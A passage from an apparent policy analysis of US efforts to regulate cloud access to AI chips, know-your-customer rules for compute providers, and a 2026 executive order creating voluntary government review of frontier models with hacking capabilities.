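Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill in 2025 to add remote access to the export control statute. The Associated Press reported in mid-November 2026 that the bill had passed the House and that senators were working on other proposals. Lawler told the House that controls on physical exports let China "access our tech through the cloud".

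His bill would matter even with the November rule in force. If Congress made remote access a controlled activity in its own right, the bureau could require a license when a Chinese company rents chips in Virginia. The bureau would no longer have to describe a new customer as a transfer of hardware, which would remove the best legal argument against section 744.24. But the bill would allow Commerce to control remote access without requiring it to, and export controls are strictest for advanced equipment. Renting the ordinary servers that hackers use would probably still not require a license.

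The Senate proposals that the Associated Press described are also about chips. They would let Congress review licenses for advanced AI chips going to China, have Commerce track chips to make sure they are not diverted, and press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. None would require cloud companies to verify foreign customers in general. The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, a Senate bill from December 2024, came closer. It would have set know-your-customer standards for companies that rent out large amounts of advanced computing power, but it expired two weeks later when that Congress ended.

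Congress has paid much more attention to Chinese companies' use of AI chips than to the original problem of anonymous hackers on American servers. A law on anonymous hackers could be quite short, since Congress has the know-your-customer rules for banks as a model and Commerce has already drafted most of the details. It could cover both American and foreign customers, settle the conflict with the Stored Communications Act, and say how long providers must keep their records. Its sponsors would still face opposition from the trade groups that opposed the 2024 proposal, because those groups mostly objected to the checks themselves and not just to the use of IEEPA.

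### Voluntary review of frontier models

In June 2026, President Trump took a different approach to the most capable American models with Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary review of models with advanced hacking abilities and invokes no statute. The president's authority as head of the executive branch lets him tell federal agencies to offer tests and advice, but he generally cannot order a private company to accept them unless Congress has given him that power. The Supreme Court applied this limit in 1952 when it stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills.

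A voluntary program has advantages over the emergency orders. It can include purely American projects, and it leaves little to challenge in court. Officials can test what a model does and change the tests without writing a new regulation. Developers have reasons to take part, because government experts may know about threats that they do not, and a company that has cooperated is in a better position if its model later causes harm.

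The main weakness is that developers can decline, and they are most tempted to when they expect bad results or are racing a competitor to release a model. Foreign developers have even less reason to take part, so the order could not replace the training reports.

An arrangement without a statute can also disadvantage the companies that take part. The government is a large customer of AI developers and grants many of the licenses and permits they need, so a company may not feel free to refuse. A regulation would specify what officials can demand, and a statute might give the company a right to appeal or protect its test results from disclosure. In a voluntary review, the company has to negotiate those protections, and a small developer has much less bargaining power than Anthropic or OpenAI.
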